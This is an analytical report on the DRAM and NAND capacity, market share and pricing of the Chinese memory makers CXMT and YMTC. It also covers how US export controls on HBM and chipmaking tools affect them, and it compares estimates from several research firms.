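# Capacity and Global Market Share of the Chinese Memory Makers CXMT and YMTC

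## Memory chips, the two companies and how output is counted

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) are China's largest makers of memory chips. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. YMTC makes NAND flash, which stores files. Both companies were founded in 2016 and entered markets that a handful of Korean, American and Japanese firms controlled. Both are now large enough that investors ask whether Chinese output will push down memory prices. China's plans to make its own AI chips also depend heavily on CXMT. For most of their history, neither company published regular accounts, so outside analysts estimate how much they make. The estimates differ, partly because analysts often measure different things.

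### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data that a processor is working on. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly and loses its contents when the power goes off. Makers sell it as DDR4 and DDR5 for computers and as LPDDR for phones. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, which suits it to phones and solid-state drives. NAND makers fit more data on a chip by stacking memory cells in layers, and the layer count is a rough guide to how advanced the chip is.

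High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM built by stacking dies (single pieces of chip silicon) on a base die and connecting them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical holes filled with metal. One finished unit is called a stack, and "8-high" or "12-high" gives the number of DRAM dies in it. The generations, in order, are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). An ordinary circuit board can't carry that many, so the stack sits right beside the processor.

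All that wiring keeps the processor supplied with data. To produce each new token (roughly, a word or part of one), a chip running a language model must read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 27 milliseconds. A model that fills the memory therefore cannot give a single user more than about 37 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users with each read, but Patel and colleagues still find that bandwidth limits most of this work. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. The research group Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck for Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

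HBM also uses more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM because the vias take space on every die. One generation of SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 holds 0.16. Switching a factory from ordinary DRAM to HBM requires extra tools to etch and fill the vias, and those tools are the main obstacle.

### The two companies

CXMT grew out of a project that Zhu Yiming, a chip designer who had returned from Silicon Valley, started in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. The city's investment vehicles paid RMB 14.4 billion of the RMB 18 billion first phase, or 80%. The technology came largely from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a patent-licensing firm bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 and licensed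 a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders once said that they also had some 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. Engineers from Qimonda and American firms joined CXMT, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, when it still had an accumulated deficit of about RMB 36.65 billion. Its rivals are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which together account for 97% of HBM wafer production by Grunewald and Akula's count.

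YMTC, based in Wuhan, was founded in December 2016. *Inside YMTC's IPO plans* (Liu, 2026) describes it as China's leader in 3D NAND, a layered type of flash memory used in solid-state drives, phones and data centres. Its early backers included China's national chip fund, the province of Hubei and Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-linked group that had taken over Qimonda's research centre in Xi'an. YMTC competes with the same three companies as CXMT, and also with Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States. The United States has restricted YMTC much more tightly than CXMT, for diplomatic reasons as much as technological ones.

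### Wafers, bits, revenue and stacks

The usual measure of capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of silicon wafers a factory can begin processing each month. Bit share, or shipment share, is a company's percentage of the memory bits the industry ships in a period. Revenue share is its percentage of the money buyers spend on memory. A company's share can differ between these measures in the same month.

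Suppose that two invented firms, North and South, make all the world's DRAM and sell everything they make.

| | North | South | South's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Terabytes per wafer | 3 | 2 | |
| Terabytes shipped | 300,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| Price per gigabyte | $10 | $7.50 | |
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 33% |

South gets fewer bits from each wafer either because its manufacturing process is older, which makes its memory cells larger, or because its yield (the fraction of dies that work) is lower. Its average selling price, which is revenue divided by bits, is lower because it sells mostly to phone makers while North sells to data centres. If South's price rises to $10, its revenue share goes from 33% to 40% with no change in wafer output. If South moves 20,000 of its wafers to HBM and gets a third as many bits from each, its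 bit share drops to just under 37% while its capacity share stays at 50%. A third is realistic, if anything slightly high, since Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM.

CXMT's actual figures follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues put its 2025 share of the world's DRAM bits at 9% and its share of capacity higher, at about 13% in one passage and 11% in another. One capacity figure may be for the end of the year and the other an average over the year. The two can easily differ by that much for a company adding production lines this quickly.

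Chip designers care about the number of finished HBM stacks, and estimating it from wafer counts requires several more assumptions. The analyst multiplies the number of wafers the TSV tools can process by the dies on each wafer, then by front-end yield to get the number of working dies. Dividing by eight or twelve, the number of dies in a stack, gives the possible stacks, and multiplying by back-end yield gives the number that survive bonding and packaging. Bonding losses compound, so a small error in the assumed success rate per bond causes a much larger error in the stack estimate. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-high stacks and 89% of 12-high stacks survive bonding. At 97% per bond, the figures fall to 78% and 69%.

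People also confuse dies with stacks. Grunewald and Akula forecast that Chinese firms could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each if 70% of the packaged chips work. That calculation is correct only if the 7 million are stacks, because 7 million dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks.

### Where the estimates come from

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, surveys memory makers and their customers about prices and output and combines the answers with company reports. Counterpoint, based in Hong Kong, uses broadly similar methods and sells regular "trackers" of shipments and revenue. Both firms make their money from subscriptions but publish headline market shares for free, and the press repeats them. These free releases rarely show how the figures were calculated, so it is hard to tell how much of a given CXMT figure came from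 a survey and how much from a model. This matters less for Samsung or Micron, because the estimates can be checked against their quarterly accounts.

SemiAnalysis, an American firm, tracks factory construction and equipment purchases, talks to people in the industry, and uses what it learns to model each supplier's wafer starts, TSV capacity, bits and prices. It sells these models, mainly to investors and chip companies, and advertises them in its free articles. Wang and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, say they update their model much faster than TrendForce does, which may be true but is also a claim that helps sell the model.

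SemiAnalysis also takes a side on policy. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls on the Trump administration to blacklist CXMT immediately and argues that no HBM should reach China. It also uses its main forecast, that Huawei would run short of HBM, as evidence that export controls work. The forecast may be sound, but it rests on yields and stockpiles that outsiders cannot check, so a second source matters more for it than for an estimate of CXMT's revenue.

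CXMT's revenue has been much easier to check since December 2025, when the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application to list its shares and the company had to disclose its sales, margins, product mix, owners and spending plans. According to Wang and colleagues, DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue, so HBM can have brought in no more than about 1%. CXMT planned to spend RMB 29.5 billion from the share sale, and none of the projects it listed was for HBM.

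The filings still need careful reading. In December 2025 CXMT expected its parent company to lose between RMB 0.6 billion and 1.6 billion for the year, but five months later it reported a profit of RMB 1.87 billion. It also counts in full the results of two factory companies in which it has most of the votes but less than a third of the economic interest. That is the right treatment for market share, because CXMT controls what those factories make, but only about a quarter of the consolidated profit belongs to the parent's shareholders. Outsiders can also learn little from a prospectus about the yield of an HBM line.

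Less information was available about YMTC. Its parent company only began "tutoring", the coaching by brokers that comes before a Chinese share listing, in May 2026, so there was no prospectus on which to base estimates of YMTC's output through 2025.

### US export controls

The US Commerce Department restricts exports mainly by naming the buyer or by describing the goods. Its Entity List names buyers, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. These licences are hard to get. The department added YMTC to the list in December 2022 but has never listed CXMT.

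On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software, and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Many of the equipment controls depend on whether a factory makes "advanced-node" chips. For NAND, that means 128 layers or more, and one of the tests for DRAM is a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (Holland & Knight, 2024). These limits apply to CXMT's factories whether or not the company is on any list. However, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers are exempt from part of the package because their governments run their own export controls.

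The same package restricted HBM for the first time. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a stack of any generation needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS added that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." An HBM2 stack running at the standard 256 gigabytes per second would have to cover at least 128 square millimetres to avoid the licence requirement, and HBM2 stacks are smaller than that. The limit therefore covers both HBM2 and HBM2E, which is also how the lawyers read it in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Writing for SemiAnalysis in 2025, Patel and colleagues wrongly described the limit as covering only HBM more advanced than HBM2E. Wang and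 colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, wrote in 2026 that it covered HBM2E and above, which is still too narrow because it leaves out HBM2.

The HBM rule covers stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in Korea, because they use American technology, and BIS refuses licences for Chinese buyers by default. A narrow exception applies to stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. To qualify, the seller must be American or from an allied country, the stacks must go straight to the packaging site, and the chips that contain them must generally fall below the performance limits for AI processors. The rule also excludes HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate limits cover the processor. Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and Chinese buyers stockpiled millions of Samsung's stacks that month.

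CXMT was not among the 140 names. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. Because CXMT was left off, an American supplier can sell it any equipment that the rules on goods do not cover, but would need a licence to sell the same equipment to YMTC. CXMT is on a weaker list, the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies", which mainly limits dealings with the Pentagon. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it on after a review in June 2026, and CXMT is now suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). YMTC is also on the register, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (June 2026).

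Pressure to restrict CXMT further was growing at the end of 2026. According to Shepardson (2026), in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, the administration had held off blacklisting CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others, and by 12 November it had added no one to the Entity List for over a year. That day Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Secretary to shut CXMT out of the American market and cut it off from American technology. Additions resumed on 23 November with seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), but CXMT was not among them.

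The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own half or more, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year as part of a trade deal with China, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the suspension ends then, the rule will apply to YMTC's majority-owned subsidiaries even where the Entity List does not name them. It would apply to CXMT only if listed organisations together owned at least half of the company.

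## CXMT's DRAM capacity, market share and effect on prices

CXMT could start about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Wang and colleagues expect about 350,000 by the end of 2026. That would leave it just behind Micron (385,000) and well behind SK Hynix (595,000) and Samsung (720,000). CXMT trails Micron by much more in revenue, earning less than half as much in the third quarter of 2026, partly because it gets fewer bits from each wafer and partly because it sells less of the expensive memory used in data centres.

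### Wafer capacity

SemiAnalysis has lowered its estimate of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025 but raised its long-range forecast. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues put capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month and expected 300,000 by the end of the year. If the later figure of 265,000 is right, CXMT added about 15,000 in those four months instead of nearly 50,000. The long-range forecast rose from 490,000 in 2030 to 500,000 by the end of 2028. The 2025 article also gives a figure of 257,000 wafers a month for 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a capacity of 300,000 at the end of 2025 unless the lower figure is for actual output.

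Counterpoint Research (2026) gave an estimate of 320,000 in July, and in August TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) cited a Reuters figure of about 300,000. Both estimates roughly fit a steady climb from 265,000 to 350,000 over the year, which would reach about 310,000 in July.

| Published | Source | Wafers per month at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
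| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | just over 250,000 | 300,000 by end of 2025; 490,000 in 2030 |
| June 2026 | Wang and colleagues | 265,000 (end of 2025) | 350,000 by end of 2026; 420,000 by end of 2027; 500,000 by end of 2028 |
| July 2026 | Counterpoint Research | 320,000 | 420,000 by 2027; double by 2030; triple by 2035 |
| August 2026 | Reuters, in TrendForce | about 300,000 | over 600,000, no date |

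TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026) also cites the outlet Dealsite for 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis had published the same numbers two months earlier, so both may come from one estimate.

The figure of 600,000 depends on new factories in Shanghai and Hefei and on another that CXMT is still discussing with local authorities. Wang and colleagues think the Shanghai site alone could eventually run more than 400,000 wafers a month. Most of these factories haven't been built yet, and an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast was off by 35,000 wafers when looking only four months ahead.

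Money is less of a constraint for CXMT since its share sale in July 2026, which raised RMB 57.9 billion ($8.55 billion), according to Counterpoint, nearly twice the planned sum. The offer price of RMB 8.66 valued the company at $80–85 billion. *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's market value had reached RMB 3.68 trillion ($545 billion) by 4 August, in the second week of trading.

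CXMT made a net profit of RMB 77.6 billion in the first half of 2026 (Reuters, 2026), more than it raised in its listing. The share of profit attributable to the parent's shareholders has also risen from one quarter in 2025. The company's guidance for the first half, reported in Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips*, implied a share of about three quarters.

### How many bits CXMT gets from a wafer

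The shares that Wang and colleagues give CXMT for 2025, 9% of bits and either 13% or 11% of wafers, are enough to compare its output per wafer with its rivals'. With a share *b* of the bits and a share *w* of the wafers, CXMT's output per wafer relative to everyone else's is

$$\frac{b/w}{(1-b)/(1-w)}$$

For 9% and 13% this comes to 0.66, so a CXMT wafer yields about a third fewer bits than a rival's. For 9% and 11% it comes to 0.80, or about a fifth fewer, so the result depends heavily on which capacity figure is used.

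The 13% is almost certainly a year-end figure. Subtracting the wafers that Wang and colleagues expect each company to add in 2026 gives 705,000 for Samsung, 535,000 for SK Hynix and 355,000 for Micron at the end of 2025. CXMT's 265,000 is 14% of the total for the four, and including the smaller makers would lower that to about 13%. If the 11% is the year's average, it is the better match for 2025 shipments, because the lines that CXMT switched on in November count fully towards year-end capacity but added few bits to that year's shipments.

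A second correction works in the opposite direction. CXMT's rivals use many of their wafers for HBM, which yields about a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM, while CXMT uses almost none. If rivals gave a fifth of their wafers to HBM, their average bit output per wafer would be 13% lower than if they made only ordinary DRAM. CXMT's ratio for ordinary DRAM alone would then drop from 0.80 to 0.69, or from 0.66 to 0.57.

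Wang and colleagues estimate that a bit of DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs the three leaders. If a processed wafer cost every company the same, CXMT would be getting less than 0.77 times as many bits from each wafer as the leaders. Chinese wafers may cost more or less than Korean ones, so this is only a rough check, but it fits a ratio of about 0.7 better than one of 0.8.

CXMT's older manufacturing process explains at least part of the gap. The company makes most of its DRAM on its fourth-generation process, G4, and can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools that its rivals use to print smaller cells. It is unclear how much yield adds to the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yield is still below the 85–90% usual for a mature process of this kind, but TrendForce's August article cites a Chinese report of a 90% yield on CXMT's 17-nanometre DDR5 chips.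 If that report is right, CXMT can gain little from producing fewer faulty dies and will need smaller cells or more wafers to catch up.

### Share of revenue

TrendForce and Counterpoint report similar figures for CXMT's share of DRAM revenue. The TrendForce figures for the first half of 2026 come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Most of the Counterpoint figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the latest quarter comes from 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026).

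| | TrendForce | Counterpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | | 4% |
| Q3 2025 | | 5% |
| Q4 2025 | | 8% |
| Q1 2026 | 7.6% | 8% |
| Q2 2026 | 9.5% | 10% |
| Q3 2026 | 9.2% (calculated) | 9% |

The calculated revenue share is CXMT's reported revenue of $17.8 billion (Zhang, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, 2026) divided by TrendForce's market total of $192.6 billion (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

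CXMT's revenue share doubled in a year, but its share of bits barely changed. SemiAnalysis puts its bit share at 9% for 2025, and Counterpoint puts it at roughly 9% in July 2026, so most of the revenue gain came from higher prices. In the last quarter of 2025, CXMT's average selling price rose 68%. Samsung's rose about 40%, the steepest increase among the three leaders according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

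CXMT's share fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026 because its revenue rose 19% while the market grew 24.5%. SK Hynix grew 43% after sharp price increases for cloud customers. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) adds that Counterpoint expects further pressure on CXMT's share in the fourth quarter, when rivals ship more of the expensive HBM4.

Counterpoint's figure for CXMT's share of the global DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 changed from 7% to 10% within a month. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* carries Counterpoint's August release, in which Chen gives the share as 7% and CXMT's revenue is reported to have grown 716% in a year. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) reported the 10% figure on 4 September.

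The most likely reason for the change is CXMT's accounts, which came out in between, on 28 August. They showed first-half revenue of $22.4 billion. Subtracting the first quarter's $7.3 billion leaves about $15 billion for the second quarter, whereas a 7% share would have meant roughly $11 billion. An analyst working in July had reason to underestimate revenue, because CXMT's filing had indicated little more than $16 billion for the whole half.

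The other companies' shares fit this explanation. In August, Counterpoint put Samsung's share at 39%, SK Hynix's at 26% and Micron's at 25%. If CXMT's revenue is raised until it makes up 10% of the total and nothing else changes, those shares fall to 38%, 25% and 24%, the same as in Counterpoint's September table. TechNode's article combines CXMT's new 10% share with its rivals' August shares, which adds up to 100% and leaves nothing for other DRAM makers.

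### DDR4 and prices before the shortage

CXMT used to compete mainly on price but no longer does, according to a person familiar with Samsung cited in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. CXMT's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was −113% in 2023 and −4.7% in 2024, so in 2023 it spent more than twice as much making its chips as it earned from selling them. These losses are consistent with heavy discounting, but they alone don't show that CXMT undercut its competitors, because a new factory with poor yields and half-empty lines would lose money at the market price too.

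CXMT's sales were also small, at about $1.2 billion in 2023 and $3.3 billion in 2024, so it could not have set the price of DRAM as a whole. It could have had more effect on the prices of the older chips it specialised in, mainly DDR4 and its phone equivalent, LPDDR4X.

Contract prices, which memory makers negotiate with their large customers, began to rise in the second quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025) attributes the rise to PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies buying more, which cleared suppliers' inventories faster. This suggests that unsold stock and weak demand had been major reasons for the earlier low prices. DDR4 was still cheap that quarter, and SK Hynix sold enough of it to slow the rise in its average price.

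Supply of the older chips then tightened because their makers moved to newer products. According to the summary of TrendForce's *CXMT*, Korean and American suppliers shifted production away from LPDDR4X, which caused a shortage and helped CXMT expand quickly. By September 2025 CXMT was also winding down DDR4, although Patel and colleagues describe that business as profitable. DDR4 and DDR3 contract prices rose sharply again in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue grew by 68% at Nanya and 76% at Winbond, two Taiwanese makers that still supply the older chips.

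Demand and the leading makers' choice of products clearly affected DRAM prices more in 2025 than CXMT's added output did. CXMT's revenue grew 156% that year, yet its average selling price rose 63% in the third quarter and 68% in the fourth. This is weaker evidence about 2024, because the same extra supply lowers prices more when buyers already have too much stock. CXMT probably deepened the slump in DDR4 and LPDDR4X prices, but the size of its effect is unknown because nobody knows what the Korean makers would have charged without it.

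### The 2026 shortage

By 2026 CXMT's discount had almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues put its average first-quarter price 5–10% below those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In August TrendForce cited the same range from Dealsite, along with a Nikkei report that CXMT charged as much as Samsung. A merchant in Shenzhen's electronics market told Yicai that CXMT's products cost about as much as Samsung's or more, and attributed this to tight supply rather than better chips.

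Market shares give a rough estimate of how CXMT's prices compared with its rivals'. In the first quarter, CXMT took 7.6% of the revenue. If it shipped 9% of the bits, its average price was 17% below everyone else's, a wider gap than Wang and colleagues found. A bit share of 8.5%, which also rounds to 9%, would narrow the gap to 11%. In the second quarter, its revenue share rose to 9.5%. Unless its bit share had also grown, CXMT was earning at least as much per bit as its rivals. That is plausible, because HBM prices had fallen and SK Hynix had signed long-term contracts before the steepest price increases. Neither affected CXMT much, since it sold almost entirely ordinary DRAM.

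Higher prices also account for most of CXMT's growth. In the first quarter it shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter and charged 57% more per bit. Its average price more than quadrupled in the three quarters to March 2026. Volume has mattered more since then, according to its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, who told investors in November that added capacity, higher factory utilization and better yields had also contributed to growth. Prices drove growth in the wider market too. Counterpoint found that DRAM makers shipped only about 4% more bits in the third quarter of 2026, while their revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier.

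At prices this high, CXMT's cost disadvantage has little effect on its margin. Its gross margin was 37.8% in 2025, passed 70% in the first quarter of 2026 and reached 87% in the second, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). In the third quarter it was 89.5%, so production costs were 10.5% of revenue. At the same prices, a rival whose costs were lower by the amount Wang and colleagues estimate would have spent about 8% of revenue on production, less than three percentage points below CXMT's share.

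The disadvantage would return if prices fell. A 90% drop from the third-quarter level, with costs unchanged, would take CXMT back to its 2024 margin of −4.7% and leave that rival with a margin of nearly 20%. Such a large fall is conceivable, since reversing just the increases from mid-2025 to March 2026 would cut prices by more than three quarters, and prices have risen further since.

CXMT has so far done little to relieve the shortage outside China. Overseas sales, excluding Hong Kong, made up 3% of its revenue in 2025. Its main product is phone memory, and a supply-chain source told Yicai that more than 30% of non-Huawei Android phones sold in China use its chips. HP, Asus and Acer have begun putting CXMT memory in some notebooks, but in limited volumes, because CXMT is reserving much of its capacity for Chinese customers such as Huawei.

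### The fear of a glut

Investors worry that CXMT will keep adding capacity until it floods the market. Counterpoint argues that a DRAM maker needs at least 15% of the market to pay for each new generation of factories, and cites Taiwan's makers, which slipped below that level in 2008 and ended up with around 3%. In its base case, Counterpoint expects CXMT to hold only 11% of the market by bits in 2028 and to pass 20% in 2035. By this reasoning, CXMT will have to keep expanding for years, regardless of prices.

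Wang and colleagues think fears of oversupply are overdone for at least the next two years. They expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027, even after counting every company's new lines and assuming that factories run almost full. They also argue that CXMT can't expand much faster, because factories take so long to build, and that it doesn't want to drive down the prices it profits from.

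They expect CXMT to supply 12% of the world's bits in 2027 from 420,000 wafers a month. The shortfall is about as large, so closing it would take roughly another 420,000 wafers a month, which nobody could add in a year. Counterpoint also expects the shortage to last, since the main new factories will not open until 2028. Price increases are slowing, though. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 but only 10–15% in the fourth, because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of what customers buy and makers of PCs and phones can't afford to pay much more.

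SemiAnalysis's reply makes a strong case on supply for the next two years, but its weak point is demand. The forecast shortage of 10–15% depends on cloud companies continuing to buy memory for AI at the expected rate, and a cut in their spending could remove it even without more supply from CXMT.

The risk to prices is greater from 2028, but most of the new supply will come from non-Chinese makers. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will account for 45% of the wafers that the four largest makers add in 2026, but only 20% in 2028, when it adds 80,000 and the other three add 315,000. If all that capacity starts up as demand weakens, CXMT will probably be the first of the four to lose money, because each bit costs it more to make. It may not cut output as an ordinary company would, because its state backers kept paying for new lines even when its losses exceeded its sales. If they did so again,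 low prices would last longer for everyone.

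## YMTC's share of NAND flash and its progress under US restrictions

YMTC shipped between 14% and 16.5% of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the third-largest supplier by volume. It kept growing after the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022, partly because its rivals focused their investment on DRAM. The growth also came partly from Xtacking, a manufacturing method that fits more data on a chip without adding layers.

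### How Xtacking works

A NAND chip has an array of memory cells and control circuits that read, write and erase them. Before Xtacking, according to KrASIA, manufacturers put the circuits either beside the array or underneath it. Circuits beside the array take up space that could hold data. Putting them underneath saves that space, but the factory has to build them first, and they must then withstand the heat of making the cells on top.

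YMTC makes the two parts separately and then joins them:

1. It makes the control circuits on one wafer, with a process suited to logic chips.
2. On a second wafer it lays down a tall stack of thin films, etches narrow holes through the stack and fills them to form vertical strings of cells.
3. It gives both wafers matching metal pads, turns one wafer over and bonds them face to face, so that each pad meets its partner.
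4. It thins the back of the cell wafer, adds the outer wiring and cuts the bonded pair into chips.

The alignment has to be very precise. Yole Group measured a mismatch of only 22 nanometres between pads in YMTC's 232-layer chip. The method also uses two processed wafers for every finished one. YMTC has still used it in every generation after its first, a 32-layer chip, according to *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology* by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that buys chips and takes them apart.

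The hardest part of adding layers is etching straight holes through a taller stack, and bonding doesn't help with that. Like other makers, YMTC builds the stack in two decks and etches each one separately. TechInsights counted 69 and 72 gates (conducting layers) in the two decks of the 128-layer chip. A later chip has decks of 150 and 144 gates, so YMTC's etching must have improved a great deal too.

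Bonding lets a chip hold more data at a given number of layers. TechInsights measured 12.66 gigabits per square millimetre in YMTC's 160-layer chip, while Yole Group gives 10.9 for Samsung's 176-layer chip and 10.29 for Micron's. The extra density helps YMTC a lot because it can't easily buy the tools for taller stacks. TechInsights also attributes some of the density to a new arrangement of the vertical channels.

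### Layer counts before and after the Entity List

| | YMTC's active layers | Total gates | Gigabits per mm² | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 128 | 141 | 8.48 | 128 (Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix) |
| Late 2022 | 232 | | 15.47 | 232 (Micron, just shipping); 238 (SK Hynix, in development); 112 (Kioxia) |
| 2024 | 160 | 180 | 12.66 | 232 (Micron) |
| Early 2025 | about 270, or 232 | 294 | over 20 | 286 (Samsung) and 321 (SK Hynix), neither yet found on sale |
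| August 2026 | 267; over 300 in development | | | 321 (SK Hynix, output growing) |

YMTC briefly led the industry when its 232-layer chip became the first with more than 200 layers that TechInsights found on the market, just before the company's Entity List designation took effect. The listing did not immediately stop production of that design. In July 2023 YMTC launched a drive with a 232-layer chip that stored four bits per cell. TechInsights' *China Does It Again* reports that this chip had the highest density of any NAND product then on sale.

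TechInsights reported in "1 Step Forward, 70 Layers Back" that YMTC's next new design had 160 layers, down from 232. Density fell by 18%, less than the 31% drop in layers, because each layer held about 19% more data. According to a reprint on the Chinese site Vgover, TechInsights later linked a twin-peaks symbol on the die to YMTC's switch to Chinese tools and materials. The symbol is weak evidence of that switch, but a drop in layers is what one would expect if YMTC had to rebuild its process around less capable equipment.

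The 294-gate chip followed in early 2025. It was the first chip storing three bits per cell to pass 20 gigabits per square millimetre, and TechInsights concluded that YMTC seemed to have found a way around the ban.

Sources give this chip from 232 to 294 layers because not every gate stores data. Some gates switch a string of cells on and off, and others are dummies that make the chip easier to manufacture. TechInsights estimated about 270 active layers, while Yole Group and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers* both give 232. The TechInsights estimate fits better with YMTC's earlier chips. TechInsights reported that the 64-layer chip has 73 gates in all, so 12% of them store no data. The share is 9% in the 128-layer chip and 11% in the 160-layer chip. It would be 21% in this chip if only 232 of its 294 layers were active.

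In August 2026, Counterpoint Research reported that YMTC was mass-producing a 267-layer product (*Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three*, 2026). This is probably the same 294-layer chip, since 267 active layers would leave 9% idle. If so, YMTC's layer count has not risen since early 2025. SK Hynix has meanwhile moved to 321-layer NAND and is expanding its production, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

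### Share of shipments

Counterpoint put YMTC's share of NAND shipments above 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and at 13% in the third. Nikkei and DIGITIMES carried these figures to the West, and they appear in *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (NewMaxx, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Counterpoint put YMTC at 14%, just ahead of Kioxia and behind Samsung (25%) and SK Hynix (22%). YMTC's shipments had grown 22% in a year. Samsung's share had fallen from 32% two years earlier because the company was prioritizing DRAM, which earned more.

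*US sanctions push YMTC's NAND share below 5% in 2Q25* (NewMaxx, 2025) relayed a much lower estimate from DIGITIMES, which reported in October 2025 that sanctions had pushed YMTC's share below 5% in the second quarter of that year. The accounts of YMTC's parent, CCSH, make this hard to believe. CCSH had revenue of 63.2 billion yuan (about $8.8 billion) in 2025, more than 90% of it from YMTC. Counterpoint's growth rates imply that the world's NAND sales that year were between $68 billion and $77 billion, so YMTC's share of revenue must have been about 10–13% over the year.

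The 14% figure for the second quarter of 2026 was also revised. *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026) reports that Counterpoint's figure for that quarter had risen to 16.5% by October, but gives no reason for the change. The difference is too large to be due to rounding. The most likely cause is CCSH's prospectus, which came out in late August, after the first estimate, and gave analysts audited revenue and price changes.

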